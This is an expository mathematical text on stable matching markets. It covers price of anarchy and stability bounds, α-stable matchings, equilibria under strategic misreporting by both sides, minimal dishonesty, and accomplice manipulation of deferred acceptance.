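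Between the equal-value case and the unbounded example, the loss depends on how unequally partners value a match. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Hoefer (2018) prove in *Friendship, Altruism, and Reward Sharing in Stable Matching and Contribution Games* that the price of anarchy is at most 1 + R if neither partner ever values a match more than R times as much as the other does. The proof compares each optimal pair with one person's value in the stable matching, instead of with the value of a whole match. At least one member of the pair does at least as well in the stable matching, and the pair's total value is at most 1 + R times what that member gets from the pair. Each person belongs to at most one optimal pair, so summing over the pairs gives the bound.

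The bound of 1 + R is also tight. If the single people in the three-match path value the outer matches at R while their partners still value them at 1, the optimum becomes 2 + 2R and the stable welfare stays at 2 + 2ε, so the ratio approaches 1 + R as ε goes to 0. But the bound can be far above the actual loss. In the two-by-two market worth 22 or 38, R is 10, so the bound is 11, while the price of anarchy is only 1.73.

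### Simulated markets

Anshelevich and colleagues found much smaller losses than these worst cases when they drew values at random. Their markets had 100 people on each side, and each person could match with only a few others. They drew values from uniform and exponential distributions and ran each setting 200 times. Finding the worst stable matching can be hard when partners value a match differently, so they used a pessimistic figure, the sum of what each person gets in the stable matching that is worst for them.

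Even this figure averaged more than 90% of the optimum in every setting but one, which corresponds to a price of anarchy below about 1.11. In the exception, values were drawn from an exponential distribution separately for each partner, and single runs still almost never fell below 85%. The unbounded example depends on two people having enormous values that their preferred partners do not share, which independent draws rarely produce.

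Losses were larger when one side's values were 10,000 times the other's and the low-value side proposed. Stable welfare was then about 65% to 90% of the optimum. Misreporting would help here, because nearly all the welfare belongs to the receiving side and every stable matching gives each receiver at least as much as honest DA does. If the receivers truncated their lists to reach their favourite stable matching, total welfare could hardly fall and might rise considerably.

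The ratio can fall even as people get less value on average. Anshelevich and colleagues combined value that everyone agreed on with personal taste, keeping the average value of a possible match fixed. As tastes became more alike, stable matchings came closer to the optimum, but people got less on average. The optimum itself had fallen because fewer couples particularly suited each other.

Assuming independent draws may also make stable matchings look more efficient than they are. Echenique and colleagues cite SangMok Lee and Leeat Yariv's result that the stable matching is close to optimal in large markets where each pair's shared value is drawn independently. Echenique and colleagues show that correlated preferences can bring the loss back up to a factor of 2.

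### When people switch only for a large gain

In the three-match path, half the welfare is lost because two people would switch to each other for an extra ε. The better matching would stay in place if they switched only for a slightly larger gain. For α ≥ 1, a matching is α-stable if no man and woman could both multiply their values by more than α by switching to each other. Ordinary stability is the case α = 1. With a larger α, more matchings are α-stable, some with higher welfare and some with lower.

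Anshelevich and colleagues prove that when both partners get the same value from a match, every α-stable matching has at least 1/(2α) of the optimal welfare. The charging argument still works, but an optimal pair may now be worth up to α times the match it is charged to.

They also show that for α up to 2, some α-stable matching has at least α/2 of the optimal value. The proof starts from an optimal matching and goes through all possible pairs from most to least valuable. Whenever both members of a pair would gain by a factor above α, it matches them and releases their old partners. The new match is worth more than α times each of the (at most two) matches it replaces, so it is worth at least α/2 of their combined value. Later pairs are worth no more than the new match, so they never break it, and the losses do not compound. At α = 2, the optimal matching itself is α-stable.

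*Beyond Stability* (Fernandez Abad, Klumper and Schäfer, 2026) determines the trade-off for partners whose values differ by a factor of up to R. The table gives the optimal welfare divided by that of the worst and the best α-stable matching. Neither ratio can be below 1, so a smaller figure in the last column stands for a ratio of 1, meaning no loss.

| Values | Worst stable matching | Worst α-stable matching | Best α-stable matching |
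|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both partners | 2 | at most 2α | at most 2/α |
| Everyone agrees what each person is worth | 2 | at most 1 + α | at most (1 + α)/α |
| Partners differ by a factor of up to R | 1 + R | at most α(1 + R) | at most (1 + R)/α |
| Unrestricted | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |

Fernandez Abad and colleagues find a good α-stable matching by computing an optimal matching, multiplying the values of its pairs by α, and running deferred acceptance on the inflated values. Finding the best α-stable matching is NP-hard when α is just above 1, although a fast method exists for ordinary stability with strict preferences.

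In simulations where both partners valued their match equally, Anshelevich and colleagues found that α = 1.1 was enough to bring the welfare of the best α-stable matching very close to the optimum. They suggest that a matchmaker could propose a good matching and charge people for leaving it.

The worst-case bounds carry over to the reporting game, but the best-case bounds may not. Suppose a woman misreports only if it would multiply her value by more than α. As in Roth's proof, she could get any honest man who prefers her to his partner by moving him to the top of her list. This must therefore multiply her value by at most α, so the outcome is α-stable. But an α-stable matching can leave a woman without a man who would make her far better off, as long as he would gain only a little from the switch. In DA he would propose to her even for that small gain, and she would have a strong reason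 to accept.

### Distances instead of values

Emek and colleagues measure each match by a cost that both partners want to keep low, such as the distance between them, and require everyone to have a partner. The factor of 2 then fails, even though partners share the same cost. Suppose man 1 and woman 1 are 0.01 apart, each is 1 away from the other available partner, and man 2 and woman 2 are W apart. The stable matching costs W + 0.01 and the alternative costs 2, so the ratio grows without bound as W increases. When matches are measured by value, the couple left over contributes at least zero, but their cost can be arbitrarily high.

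Real distances obey the triangle inequality, which means a direct route is never longer than a detour. W can then be at most 2.01 in this example, and the loss almost vanishes, but it builds up again in larger markets. If men and women alternate at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, pairing neighbours from the left gives a total distance of 2. Pairing 1 with 2 and 0 with 3 is also stable, but gives a total of 4. With a copy of the whole group added at positions 6, 7, 8 and 9, the optimum is 4, but a stable matching can pair 1 with 2, 7 with 8, 3 with 6, and 0 with 9, for a total of 14.

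Each further doubling of the number of couples multiplies the ratio by roughly 3/2, so with n couples the price of anarchy grows like n^0.58 (the exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 3/2). Emek and colleagues prove that no arrangement does worse by more than a constant factor. Slightly shorter gaps make the bad matching the only stable one, so the price of stability grows at the same rate.

Switching costs greatly reduce the price of stability. Suppose two couples, each d apart, break up because a member of one is less than d/α from a member of the other. The abandoned partners are then at most 2d + d/α apart, which is 1 + 1/(2α) times the two old distances combined. Abandoned partners can form couples that break up in turn, and if the breakups pair couples off evenly, this can happen about log₂ n times. The total distance then grows by a factor of order n^(log₂(1 + 1/(2α))), which Emek and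 colleagues prove is the exact rate for the price of stability. For 1,000 couples, ignoring constants, this factor is about 57 at α = 1, 9 at α = 2 and 1.6 at α = 10. An α of order log n keeps the price of stability constant as the market grows. However, the worst α-stable matching can only get worse as α rises.

### The other "price of stability"

*What Price Stability?* (Boudreau and Knoblauch, 2011) uses "price of stability" for the welfare a planner gives up by insisting on a stable matching. It divides the best score of any matching by the best score of any stable matching, and takes the largest ratio over all possible preference lists. In the reporting game with honest men and truncating women, this agrees with the equilibrium definition because the best equilibrium is the best stable matching. In other games the two can differ. If the market worth 22 or 38 requires complete lists,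 the only equilibrium outcome is worth 22, so the equilibrium price of stability is 1.73. But the matching worth 38 is stable, so insisting on stability loses no welfare.

Boudreau and Knoblauch use only people's rankings of each other. They score each matching with a social welfare function, which turns those rankings into a positive number. Their utilitarian function is 1 divided by the sum of the ranks people give their partners. For markets with n ≥ 3 men and n women, they prove that the price is at least n/3.

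In their example, man 1 and woman 2 are each other's first choice. Man 2 also wants woman 2 most but has to settle for woman 3, his second-to-last choice, who likes him best. This displaces man 3, whose first choice was woman 3, and each later man is displaced in turn until man n is matched with woman 1, and they are each other's last choice. This is the only stable matching, and the ranks people give their partners add up to n² + 2. If each man instead took the woman with his own number, everyone would get a first or second choice and the sum would be 3n. With ten couples, the sum is 102 for the stable matching and 30 for the alternative.

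The price is at least n/2 if the score depends only on the worst-off person's rank, and at least n if it depends only on one particular person's rank. For some other goals, stability gives up nothing. For example, no matching can beat a stable one in a majority vote, because anyone who would do better in the alternative must have a partner there who would do worse. Otherwise, the two would block the stable matching. Supporters of the alternative therefore can't outnumber its opponents.

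Other authors measure different losses. *Note on the size of a stable matching* (2025) examines how many couples are lost by requiring stability, which is one out of two in the three-match path. In *The Large and Likely Inefficiency of Stable Matching Mechanisms*, Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues (2024) count only students' preferences, not schools' priorities. They prove that in large random markets, almost all students could get better places at once without making any student worse off.

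For typical two-sided markets, the loss depends heavily on the choice of scale. *Scaling Behavior in the Stable Marriage Problem* estimates the sum of the average man's rank for his partner and the average woman's rank for hers, in markets of n men and n women with random preference lists. The lowest possible sum is about 1.617√n, the best stable matching has about 2√n, and the worst has about n/log n. With n = 10,000, these are roughly 162, 200 and 1,090, so the price of stability is about 1.24 and the price of anarchy about 6.7. The 200 is also close to what Kupfer's conjecture implies for a market with a single strategic woman.

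The price of anarchy falls from 6.7 to about 1.05 if a partner's value is instead the share of the list ranked below them, so that a first choice is worth almost 1 and a last choice 0. The average couple's combined value is then about 1.98 in the best matching and 1.89 in the worst stable one.

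## When both sides may misreport

If men and women may both misreport their preferences, then under any stable mechanism, a matching is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium exactly when it is individually rational, meaning that nobody in it would rather be single.

### Nearly every matching is an equilibrium outcome

Roth (1985) noted half of this theorem in the closing remarks of a paper on college admissions. If everyone lists only their partner in a given individually rational matching, and anyone it leaves single lists nobody, then that matching is the only stable one under the submitted lists, so every stable mechanism must return it. A woman can't gain by changing her list, because no man except her partner lists her. The same is true for the men.

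The other half is shorter. Nobody has an unacceptable partner in equilibrium, since they could submit an empty list and stay single.

Bailey and Tovey credit the full theorem to José Alcalde and Tayfun Sönmez, who published it in the 1990s. In *Implementation of Stable Solutions to Marriage Problems* (1995), Alcalde took the theorem to mean that using stable mechanisms contradicts assuming Nash behaviour. He instead proposed a "now-or-never" choice procedure whose equilibria in undominated strategies produce exactly the stable matchings.

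The theorem still holds when the mechanism chooses randomly among the stable matchings, as Pais (2006) showed in *Random Matching in the College Admissions Problem*. Bailey and Tovey later gave their own proof. The extra step is to show that the matching is certain in equilibrium. Suppose a woman faces a lottery over several partners. If she lists only the best of them, the matching that pairs her with him stays stable. The same people are single in every stable matching, so she is now matched in all of them, and always to him because he is the only man on her list. She prefers this to the lottery, so the original lists were not an equilibrium.

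Lotteries do remove some equilibria. In an example from Pais, worker 1 and firm 1 are each other's first choice, as are worker 2 and firm 2, but each worker claims to prefer the other firm. If the firms propose under DA, each worker receives one offer, from their true first choice, and accepts it, so the lies do no harm and form an equilibrium. If a coin toss instead decides between the firm-optimal and worker-optimal stable matchings under the reported preferences, each worker has an even chance of being matched to the wrong firm. Either worker could avoid this by telling the truth, so the lies are no longer an equilibrium.

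The theorem also holds beyond one-to-one markets. *Nash implementation in a many-to-one matching market* (Juarez, Manasero and Oviedo, 2023) proves it for firms that hire several workers, provided that a firm would still want a worker if other workers became unavailable. *Probabilistic stable rules and Nash equilibrium in two-sided matching problems* (Yazıcı, 2015) covers lotteries in markets where both sides may have several partners, also assuming that nobody chooses fewer partners when more are available.

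### An infinite price of anarchy

In the two-by-two market whose full matchings are worth 22 and 38, every agent finds everyone on the other side acceptable, so all seven possible matchings are equilibrium outcomes. These are the two full matchings, four that match a single couple and are worth 11 or 19, and one that matches nobody.

The seventh outcome, in which everyone is single, arises when everyone declares everyone on the other side unacceptable. Nobody can gain by changing their list alone, because adding a person has no effect if that person's own list is empty. If n men and n women all truly prefer any partner to being single, all n² pairs block this outcome, so the stability ratio and therefore the price of anarchy are infinite. The price of anarchy for welfare is also infinite if being single is worth 0.

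The price of stability looks much better. Stable matchings are individually rational and therefore always equilibrium outcomes, so the price is 1 when the objective is to avoid blocking pairs. When the objective is welfare, the price is also 1 if some optimal matching gives nobody an unacceptable partner.

The best equilibrium can be much better when both sides may misreport than when the men are truthful. In the example of unbounded loss with V = 1,000, the price of stability was about 92 because man 1 and woman 1 always ended up together. If both sides may misreport, each of them can list only the partner who values them at 1,000. Neither can then match with the other by changing only their own list, so the best matching becomes an equilibrium outcome and the price of stability falls to 1. But this equilibrium holds only if man 1 and woman 1, who want each other, do not coordinate their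 reports.

The price of stability can still be infinite if the optimum matches someone with an unacceptable partner. Suppose a market has one man and one woman, and he values her at 100 while she values him at −1. Matching them is worth 99, but she can always refuse him, so every equilibrium leaves both single and is worth 0.

### When lists must be complete

Requiring everyone to rank everyone on the other side removes the infinite ratio, at least when the two sides are equal in number, because nobody can then end up single. But any matching that pairs everyone is still an equilibrium outcome.

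To see why, suppose everyone ranks their partner in the chosen matching first and orders the rest however they like. The chosen matching gives everyone their reported favourite, so it is the only stable matching under the submitted lists. If one woman changes her list, the other couples still rank each other first and stay together, so the only man available to her is her current partner.

In the worst case, man i and woman i truly rank each other last for every i. If the equilibrium matches these couples, every pair except those n couples blocks, so the stability ratio is n²/n = n. No full matching can do worse, because matched couples never block. With 100 people on each side, the price of anarchy is therefore 100, compared with 1 when the men are honest under men-proposing DA.

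For welfare in the two-by-two market, the price of anarchy is again 1.73 and the price of stability is 1, whichever column of values applies. When the men were honest and lists had to be complete, the men's favourite matching was the only possible outcome. Now the men can also bring about the women's favourite matching if each man ranks the woman he likes less first, though this only hurts the men.

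### Two ways to rule out the absurd equilibria

Listing only your assigned partner makes little sense if you prefer others, because under any stable mechanism, submitting your true list down to and including that partner never gives you a worse match and sometimes gives you a better one. An empty list is just as hard to defend, because adding your first choice can only help.

However, ruling out dominated lists does not guarantee that every equilibrium outcome is stable. Pais reports a 1991 result by Roth and Vande Vate that, under a mechanism that picks a stable matching at random, some equilibrium outcomes are unstable even if everyone only truncates their true list.

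Strong equilibria, which no group can profitably break, avoid this problem. *A mechanism implementing the stable rule in marriage problems* (1996) proves that under any stable mechanism, the outcomes of strong equilibria are exactly the matchings that are stable under the true preferences. If a man and a woman block an outcome, they can each list only the other, and every stable mechanism must then match them. Two people who coordinate can therefore break any unstable equilibrium. In the equilibrium where everyone stays single, any man and woman who prefer each other to being single can do this.

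Bailey and Tovey's minimal dishonesty rules out any lie larger than an agent needs to get her outcome, and it does not require agents to communicate. Suppose a woman's true order is man 1, man 2, man 3, single. Swapping men 2 and 3 reverses one pair, so it is a lie of size 1. Listing only man 1 is a lie of size 2, because it moves "single" above two men. When the mechanism uses a lottery, a lie counts as necessary if every smaller one would at least risk a worse partner.

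The local version considers only swaps of neighbouring entries, so people have much less to check. With ten entries, there are at most nine such swaps, compared with about 3.6 million possible lists.

Minimal dishonesty doesn't always lead to truncation. Suppose the woman above is holding man 2's offer, and man 1 will propose to her only if she rejects man 2. She could remove men 2 and 3 from her list. But if man 3 is also going to propose, she can instead rank him above man 2, accept him temporarily, and reject him when man 1 proposes. This lie is half the size, so a minimally dishonest woman would choose it.

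The equilibrium where everyone submits an empty list and stays single is not minimally dishonest. When all the other lists are empty, anyone could submit an honest list and be no worse off, so a minimally dishonest person would.

### Which mechanisms then give stable matchings

Bailey and Tovey prove that every minimally dishonest equilibrium has an outcome that is stable under the agents' true preferences if the mechanism is either fully randomised or both monotonic and independent of non-spouses. The local version of minimal dishonesty is enough for this result. They say that all but a few of the stable mechanisms in the literature qualify.

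A stable mechanism is *fully randomised* if the only agents certain of their partner are those who have the same partner in every stable matching. Tossing a coin between the men's favourite stable matching and the women's favourite meets this condition, since anyone with more than one stable partner has different partners in those two matchings. DA doesn't meet it because it is deterministic.

A mechanism is *monotonic* if moving someone up one place on your list never lowers your chance of getting them. DA is monotonic, but a mechanism that returned the stable matching with the largest sum of ranks would not be. Moving your partner up reduces the sum for the matching that pairs you, so the mechanism might switch to one that doesn't.

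*Independence of non-spouses* (INS) applies when an agent moves someone up their list past a person they have no chance of being matched with. It requires that only the person moved up may become a more likely partner. For example, a mechanism might choose between the men's and the women's favourite matching according to whether the last two names on woman 1's list are in alphabetical order. She could then change her partner by swapping two men she would never be matched with, which INS forbids.

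The proof has the same outline as the one for DA with honest men. Consider a minimally dishonest equilibrium.

1. The submitted lists have only one stable matching. For a fully randomised mechanism this is immediate, since a second stable matching would leave someone facing a lottery, and no lottery survives in equilibrium. For a monotonic INS mechanism, suppose a man lists someone he likes less than his partner directly above a woman he likes at least as much as his partner. If he swaps them back, only the better woman can become likelier, so he does at least as well with a smaller lie. It follows that everyone he lists above his partner is truly better than her, and the same is true of the women's lists. If there were a second stable matching, someone would report preferring their partner in it, and would mean it. They could get that partner by listing nobody else.
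2. Everyone is honest down to their own partner. Moving one name up a place can create new stable matchings, but only ones that match the list's owner with that person. Correcting a lie in this part of the list therefore leaves its owner with the old partner or a better one.
3. If a man and a woman blocked the outcome under their true preferences, each would rank the other above their partner on the submitted lists too. They would then block the matching that the mechanism returned as stable.

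The price of anarchy measured by blocking pairs therefore drops from infinity to 1. The price of anarchy for welfare depends on which stable matchings remain. Men-proposing DA is monotonic and satisfies INS, and as before it ends at the women's best stable matching, but this time the argument proves that the men are honest. By the second step, a man reports truthfully down to his partner, and DA never uses the rest of his list, so he gains nothing by lying about it.

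Under a fully randomised mechanism, every matching that is stable under the true preferences is the outcome of some minimally dishonest equilibrium. Bailey and Tovey construct such an equilibrium by having everyone cut their list just below their partner in the chosen matching, then correct lies one at a time, as long as the correction does not leave the liar worse off. Each correction reduces the total size of the lies, so the process must stop. The price of anarchy is then the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the worst stable matching, and the price of stability is the optimal welfare divided by that of the best, so the bounds on stable matchings apply unchanged.

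Suppose a coin toss chooses between the men's and women's favourite matchings in the two-by-two market. Honest lists give an expected welfare of 30, halfway between 22 and 38, but they are not an equilibrium. Man 1 can strike woman 2 off his list to guarantee the men's favourite matching, or woman 1 can strike man 1 off hers to guarantee the women's. Either lie gives a minimally dishonest equilibrium if everyone else is honest. The price of anarchy is 1.73, the price of stability is 1, and the truthful comparison is 30/22 or 30/38, about 1.36 or 0.79. If man 1 and woman 1 both truncate their lists, they stay single and only the other couple is matched. This outcome isn't an equilibrium, but it could easily happen if the two can't see each other's lists.

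### Where the guarantee fails

Some monotonic INS mechanisms have no minimally dishonest equilibrium in certain markets. Bailey and Tovey give the example of a mechanism that selects the egalitarian stable matching, the one with the smallest sum of the ranks that people give their partners, and breaks ties at random. In their market of three men and three women, the men's favourite stable matching gives every man his first choice and every woman her second, and the women's favourite does the reverse, so the ranks add up to 9 in each matching.

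For the men's favourite to be the only stable matching under the submitted lists, some man must strike off the woman he would have in the other matching. This is a lie of size 2, but moving her from second place to third is a lie of size 1 that raises the rival sum to 10 and still gets him his first choice, so striking her off is more dishonest than necessary. If no man strikes anyone off, both matchings remain stable, and a woman can force her own favourite by striking off her partner. The same reasoning applies with the sides reversed, so the market has no minimally dishonest equilibrium.

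Dan Gusfield and Robert Irving asked for a mechanism that guarantees the egalitarian matching when people are strategic. Bailey and Tovey prove that no fully randomised or monotonic INS mechanism guarantees it. A fully randomised one can end up at any stable matching. For monotonic INS mechanisms, they start with three men and three women with a compromise stable matching that gives everyone their second choice. A fourth couple, who are each other's first choice, are matched in every stable matching. The ranks sum to 14 in the compromise and to 17 in each side's favourite stable matching, so the compromise is egalitarian.

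If the first six people all move the unavailable member of the fourth couple from third place to second, the sum for the compromise rises to 20, while the sums for the other two matchings stay at 17. The stable matchings do not change, and a monotonic INS mechanism cannot respond to the new rankings. If some minimally dishonest equilibrium produced the compromise in the first market, essentially the same lies support it in the second, where it is no longer egalitarian.

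Stability is no longer guaranteed when colleges with several places can misreport their preferences. Bailey and Tovey reuse a market from Roth's 1985 paper in which college 1 has two places and every other college has one.

| College | Its list of students | Student | List of colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two places) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 1, 3, 2 |
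| | | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |

The only stable matching gives college 1 its two least favourite students, 3 and 4. College 1 can do better by listing only students 1 and 4. Student 3 then goes to college 3, which drops student 1 to admit her, and student 1 goes to college 1. The new lists also have only one stable matching, so the misreport works under every stable mechanism.

A minimally dishonest equilibrium could produce the truly stable matching in this market only if everyone were completely honest. But honesty isn't an equilibrium, because college 1 gains by lying. So every minimally dishonest equilibrium here, even the best one, produces a matching with a blocking pair.

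It is also not enough to assume that people tell the truth unless lying gets them something better. This assumption, called partial honesty in work on voting, treats all lies as equal. Bailey and Tovey give a market with four men and four women, where the mechanism picks a stable matching at random. Man 1 and woman 1 are each other's first choice, yet in one partially honest equilibrium both get their second choice. Man 1 has a reason not to be fully honest, since the lottery might then give him woman 3, his third choice. Partial honesty rules out lying only when the complete truth would serve him equally well, so once he has a reason to hide his interest in woman 3, he may also refuse woman 1. Woman 1 refuses him in the same way. Minimal dishonesty excludes this equilibrium, because he could put woman 1 back on top, keep woman 3 off his list and still get woman 2.

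### Do people avoid unnecessary lies?

Bailey and Tovey support their assumption with experiments in economics and psychology. They cite Uri Gneezy's finding that people do not lie unless they benefit. This finding alone counts against the equilibrium where everyone stays single, because everyone in it lies without benefiting.

The evidence that people keep their lies small is thinner. Hurkens and Kartik found that their data and Gneezy's fit a population in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they gain from it. This all-or-nothing pattern fits partial honesty just as well, and partial honesty does not guarantee stability. Lundquist and colleagues found that aversion to lying grows with the size of the lie, which is closer to what the theorem assumes. Mazar and colleagues similarly found that people cheat enough to profit but not so much that they stop thinking of themselves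 as honest.

None of these experiments asked people to rank partners for a clearing house, so they don't show that people judge a false list by the number of pairs in the wrong order. Bailey and Tovey also argue that once you know which lie gets you what you want, filling in the rest of the list truthfully takes less thought than inventing more lies. This is plausible, but working out the smallest useful lie requires knowing a lot about other people's lists. Minimal dishonesty also rules out misreporting when honesty would serve at least as well, yet laboratory subjects often do this.

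Gneezy's work also suggests that people are reluctant to lie when it would hurt someone else much more than it would help them. In the two-by-two market under men-proposing DA, woman 1's truncation raises her value by 9 and lowers each man's by 1 in the first column of values, but raises hers by 1 and lowers each man's by 9 in the second. Minimal dishonesty doesn't account for reluctance to harm others, so it predicts the lie in both cases. If people are as considerate as Gneezy's subjects, they will lie more readily in the first case, where the lie raises welfare, than in the second, where it lowers welfare.

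## Misreporting to help someone else, and lowering one's own appeal

In the games so far, people misreport to get a better partner for themselves, which men cannot do under men-proposing deferred acceptance (DA). But a man can sometimes change other people's partners without changing his own, and he may do so to help a friend or for money. A woman can also report her own preferences honestly but change the men's opinions of her before they write their lists. Strategy-proofness for proposers does not prevent either kind of manipulation, and both can lead to an equilibrium with blocking pairs even though every woman ranks the men honestly.

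### Lying on a woman's behalf

*Accomplice Manipulation of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm* (Hosseini, Umar and Vaish, 2020) studies women who get a man, called an accomplice, to misreport for them. Man 1 in the two-by-two market could be an accomplice for woman 1. If he ranks woman 2 first, both men propose to woman 2, who keeps man 1. Man 2 then proposes to woman 1, who prefers him to man 1. With the original values, this raises welfare from 22 to 38, but man 1 ends up with his true second choice.

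In their 2025 paper, Hosseini and colleagues turned this into a game in which an accomplice never accepts such a loss. There are n men and n women, and everyone submits a complete list. A set P contains the strategic pairs, each a man and a woman he is willing to help, and the same person may belong to several pairs. The women are honest, and so are the men who belong to no pair. A pair can manipulate if the man has another list that gets the woman a better partner and gets him one at least as good as he has now, both judged by true preferences. The lists form an equilibrium if no pair in P can manipulate.

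An accomplice can help someone else without losing anything himself only if he sets off a chain of rejections that comes back to him. The paper's first example illustrates this.

| Man | His list of women | Woman | Her list of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 | 3 | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 5, 3, 1, 2, 4 |
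| 5 | 5, 4, 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 |

With honest lists, men 2 and 3 both propose to woman 1, who rejects man 2. Man 2 then proposes to woman 2 and displaces man 1, who proposes to woman 1 and displaces man 3. Man 3 is matched with woman 3, his second choice. Men 4 and 5 get their first choices at once, so women 4 and 5 are left with the men they like least.

Suppose man 3 wants to help woman 4 and reports the order 4, 3, 1, 2, 5. He proposes to woman 4, who rejects man 4 in his favor. Man 4 then proposes to woman 5 and displaces man 5, who proposes to woman 4 and displaces man 3. Man 3 then proposes to woman 3 and gets her, as before. Woman 4 has moved from her last choice to her first, and man 3 is no worse off.

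But man 3 also moved woman 1 below woman 3 on his list, so he never proposes to woman 1. She therefore stays with man 2, her third choice, and the chain that used to match her with man 1 never starts. Man 3 truly prefers woman 1 to woman 3, and she prefers him to man 2, so they block the matching.

He did not need to move woman 1 down. If he reports 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 instead, both chains run and every woman gets her first choice.

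| | Honest lists | Man 3 reports 4, 3, 1, 2, 5 | Man 3 reports 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1's partner | Woman 1 | Woman 2 | Woman 1 |
| Man 2's partner | Woman 2 | Woman 1 | Woman 2 |
| Man 3's partner | Woman 3 | Woman 3 | Woman 3 |
| Man 4's partner | Woman 4 | Woman 5 | Woman 5 |
| Man 5's partner | Woman 5 | Woman 4 | Woman 4 |
| Sum of the women's ranks | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Sum of the men's ranks | 8 | 8 | 10 |
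| Blocking pairs | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both lies lower the sum of the ranks, from 21 with honest lists to 16 with the lie that creates a blocking pair and 15 with the other. So if each step down a list is equally bad for everyone, even the unstable matching here is better overall than the honest one.

### Push-up moves and why they settle down

If man 3 is willing to help both woman 4 and woman 1, they can keep him switching between lying and honesty forever. Once he has told the first lie, woman 1 wants him to be honest again, because she would then be matched with man 1 and man 3 would be no worse off. But when he is honest, woman 4 is matched with her last choice again, so she asks him to lie again. Each change is the best available to the woman who asks for it, but the process never reaches an equilibrium.

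To avoid such cycles, Hosseini and colleagues restrict the men to push-up moves, in which a man moves one or more women from below his current partner on his submitted list to above her. The lie in the last column is a push-up, but the one in the middle column is not. At any single step, the restriction does not leave the women worse off, because the 2020 work on accomplices showed that promoting a single woman achieves as much as any other lie.

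A push-up that leaves the man with the same partner cannot make an unstable matching stable. Suppose it did. Only this man's list has changed, so he must be in any pair that blocks the matching under the old lists. The push-up must have moved his partner in that matching above the woman in the blocking pair, so his partner is one of the women he promoted. But DA gives him his best stable partner under the new lists, and that is still his old partner, who ranks below all the women he promoted. No stable matching can therefore pair him with a promoted woman.

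So each push-up shrinks the set of stable matchings or leaves it unchanged. The new outcome was already stable under the old lists, and DA gave the women their worst stable matching under those lists, so no woman is worse off. The women report honestly throughout, so these comparisons reflect their true preferences.

Suppose everyone starts with honest lists, and strategic pairs take turns making push-ups that help the woman without making the man worse off. Every move gives at least one woman a better partner and harms no other woman. Each woman can improve at most n − 1 times, so the process stops within n(n − 1) moves, consistent with the n² bound that Hosseini and colleagues state. They also show that once no useful push-up remains, no other kind of lie helps either, so the final lists are an equilibrium. The resulting matching is stable under the honest lists, so the price of stability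 of the accomplice game is 1 when the objective is to avoid blocking pairs.

The order of moves can affect which stable matching the process reaches. In a computer-generated market with 30 people on each side, Hosseini and colleagues let woman 1 begin with man 22 as her accomplice in one run and man 27 in the other. Six women had different final partners in the two runs. In the first run, woman 21 could not have gained at the start but could after three other pairs had moved. An accomplice can also end up worse off even if his lie does him no immediate harm. This happened to man 22, who ended up with a worse partner than he would have had by being honest, because others lied after him.

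### How unstable an equilibrium can be

If (man 3, woman 4) is the only strategic pair in the five-by-five market, his first lie is an equilibrium because woman 4 gets her first choice and nobody else can respond by misreporting. One of the 25 possible pairs blocks the outcome, so its stability ratio is 25/24, or about 1.04.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most n²/|P|, where |P| is the number of strategic pairs. They show that no strategic pair can block an equilibrium outcome, so at least |P| of the n² pairs do not block, which gives the bound.

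According to the proof, if a strategic pair did block, the man could put the woman first on his list and be matched with her. This step needs repair because he may not get her. Suppose that man 3, after his first lie, moves woman 1 to the top of his list. She accepts him and rejects man 2. Man 2 then displaces man 1, who proposes to woman 1 and displaces man 3. Man 3 ends up with woman 3 again, while woman 1 gets man 1. The pair has still manipulated successfully, though not in the way the proof describes.

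The same thing holds in general. A man who puts the blocking woman first gets either her or his old partner, and the woman gains in both cases:

1. Before the change he did not propose to her, since she is honest and would have ended up with him or someone better. She is therefore below his old partner on his old list.
2. DA is strategy-proof for him whichever of his two lists one treats as his true preferences. If the old list were true, the new one could not get him anyone he had ranked above his old partner. If the new list were true, it would have to serve him at least as well as the old one, so it gets him his old partner or someone above her on the new list. Only his old partner and the blocking woman meet both conditions.
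3. If he gets the blocking woman, both of them gain, because they truly preferred each other to their partners.
4. If he gets his old partner, he has lost nothing. He proposed to the blocking woman first and she turned him down, so she has someone she prefers to him, and she already preferred him to her old partner.

A strategic pair that blocked an outcome could therefore always manipulate, and the bound stands.

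This bound is weak when few pairs are strategic. With one strategic pair in the five-by-five market, it allows a ratio of 25, which would mean that 24 of the 25 pairs block. A sharper bound, derived here and not in their paper, also uses the fact that a man who is in no strategic pair cannot belong to a blocking pair. He and the women are all honest, and DA never leaves a blocking pair between two honest people.

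If k men are strategic, all blocking pairs therefore lie among the nk pairs that include one of them, and the |P| strategic pairs do not block. This leaves at most nk − |P| blocking pairs, so

PoA ≤ n² ÷ (n² − nk + |P|)

With n = 5, k = 1 and |P| = 1, the bound is 25/21, or about 1.19. The true price of anarchy in the example is lower, at exactly 25/24. Man 3 ends up with woman 3 whatever he reports, because every other woman he approaches eventually rejects him. Woman 1 is the only woman he prefers to woman 3, so there can never be more than one blocking pair.

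In other markets, the sharper bound is exact. Suppose that all the men and women rank the other side in the order 1 to n, and the only strategic pair is man 1 and woman n. If man 1 reports woman n as his first choice, he gets her, and every other man gets the woman numbered one below him. Woman n has her favourite man, so the pair cannot manipulate and this is an equilibrium. But man 1 blocks with each of the other n − 1 women, which gives a ratio of n²/(n² − n + 1), and this equals the bound.

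This equilibrium is implausible. Man 1 could get his first choice by telling the truth, but his current list gives him his last. He does not switch back because, in this game, a man changes his list only when a woman he helps would gain. The rule that accomplices must not lose applies only to changes from the current lists, so it does not undo a sacrifice a man has already made.

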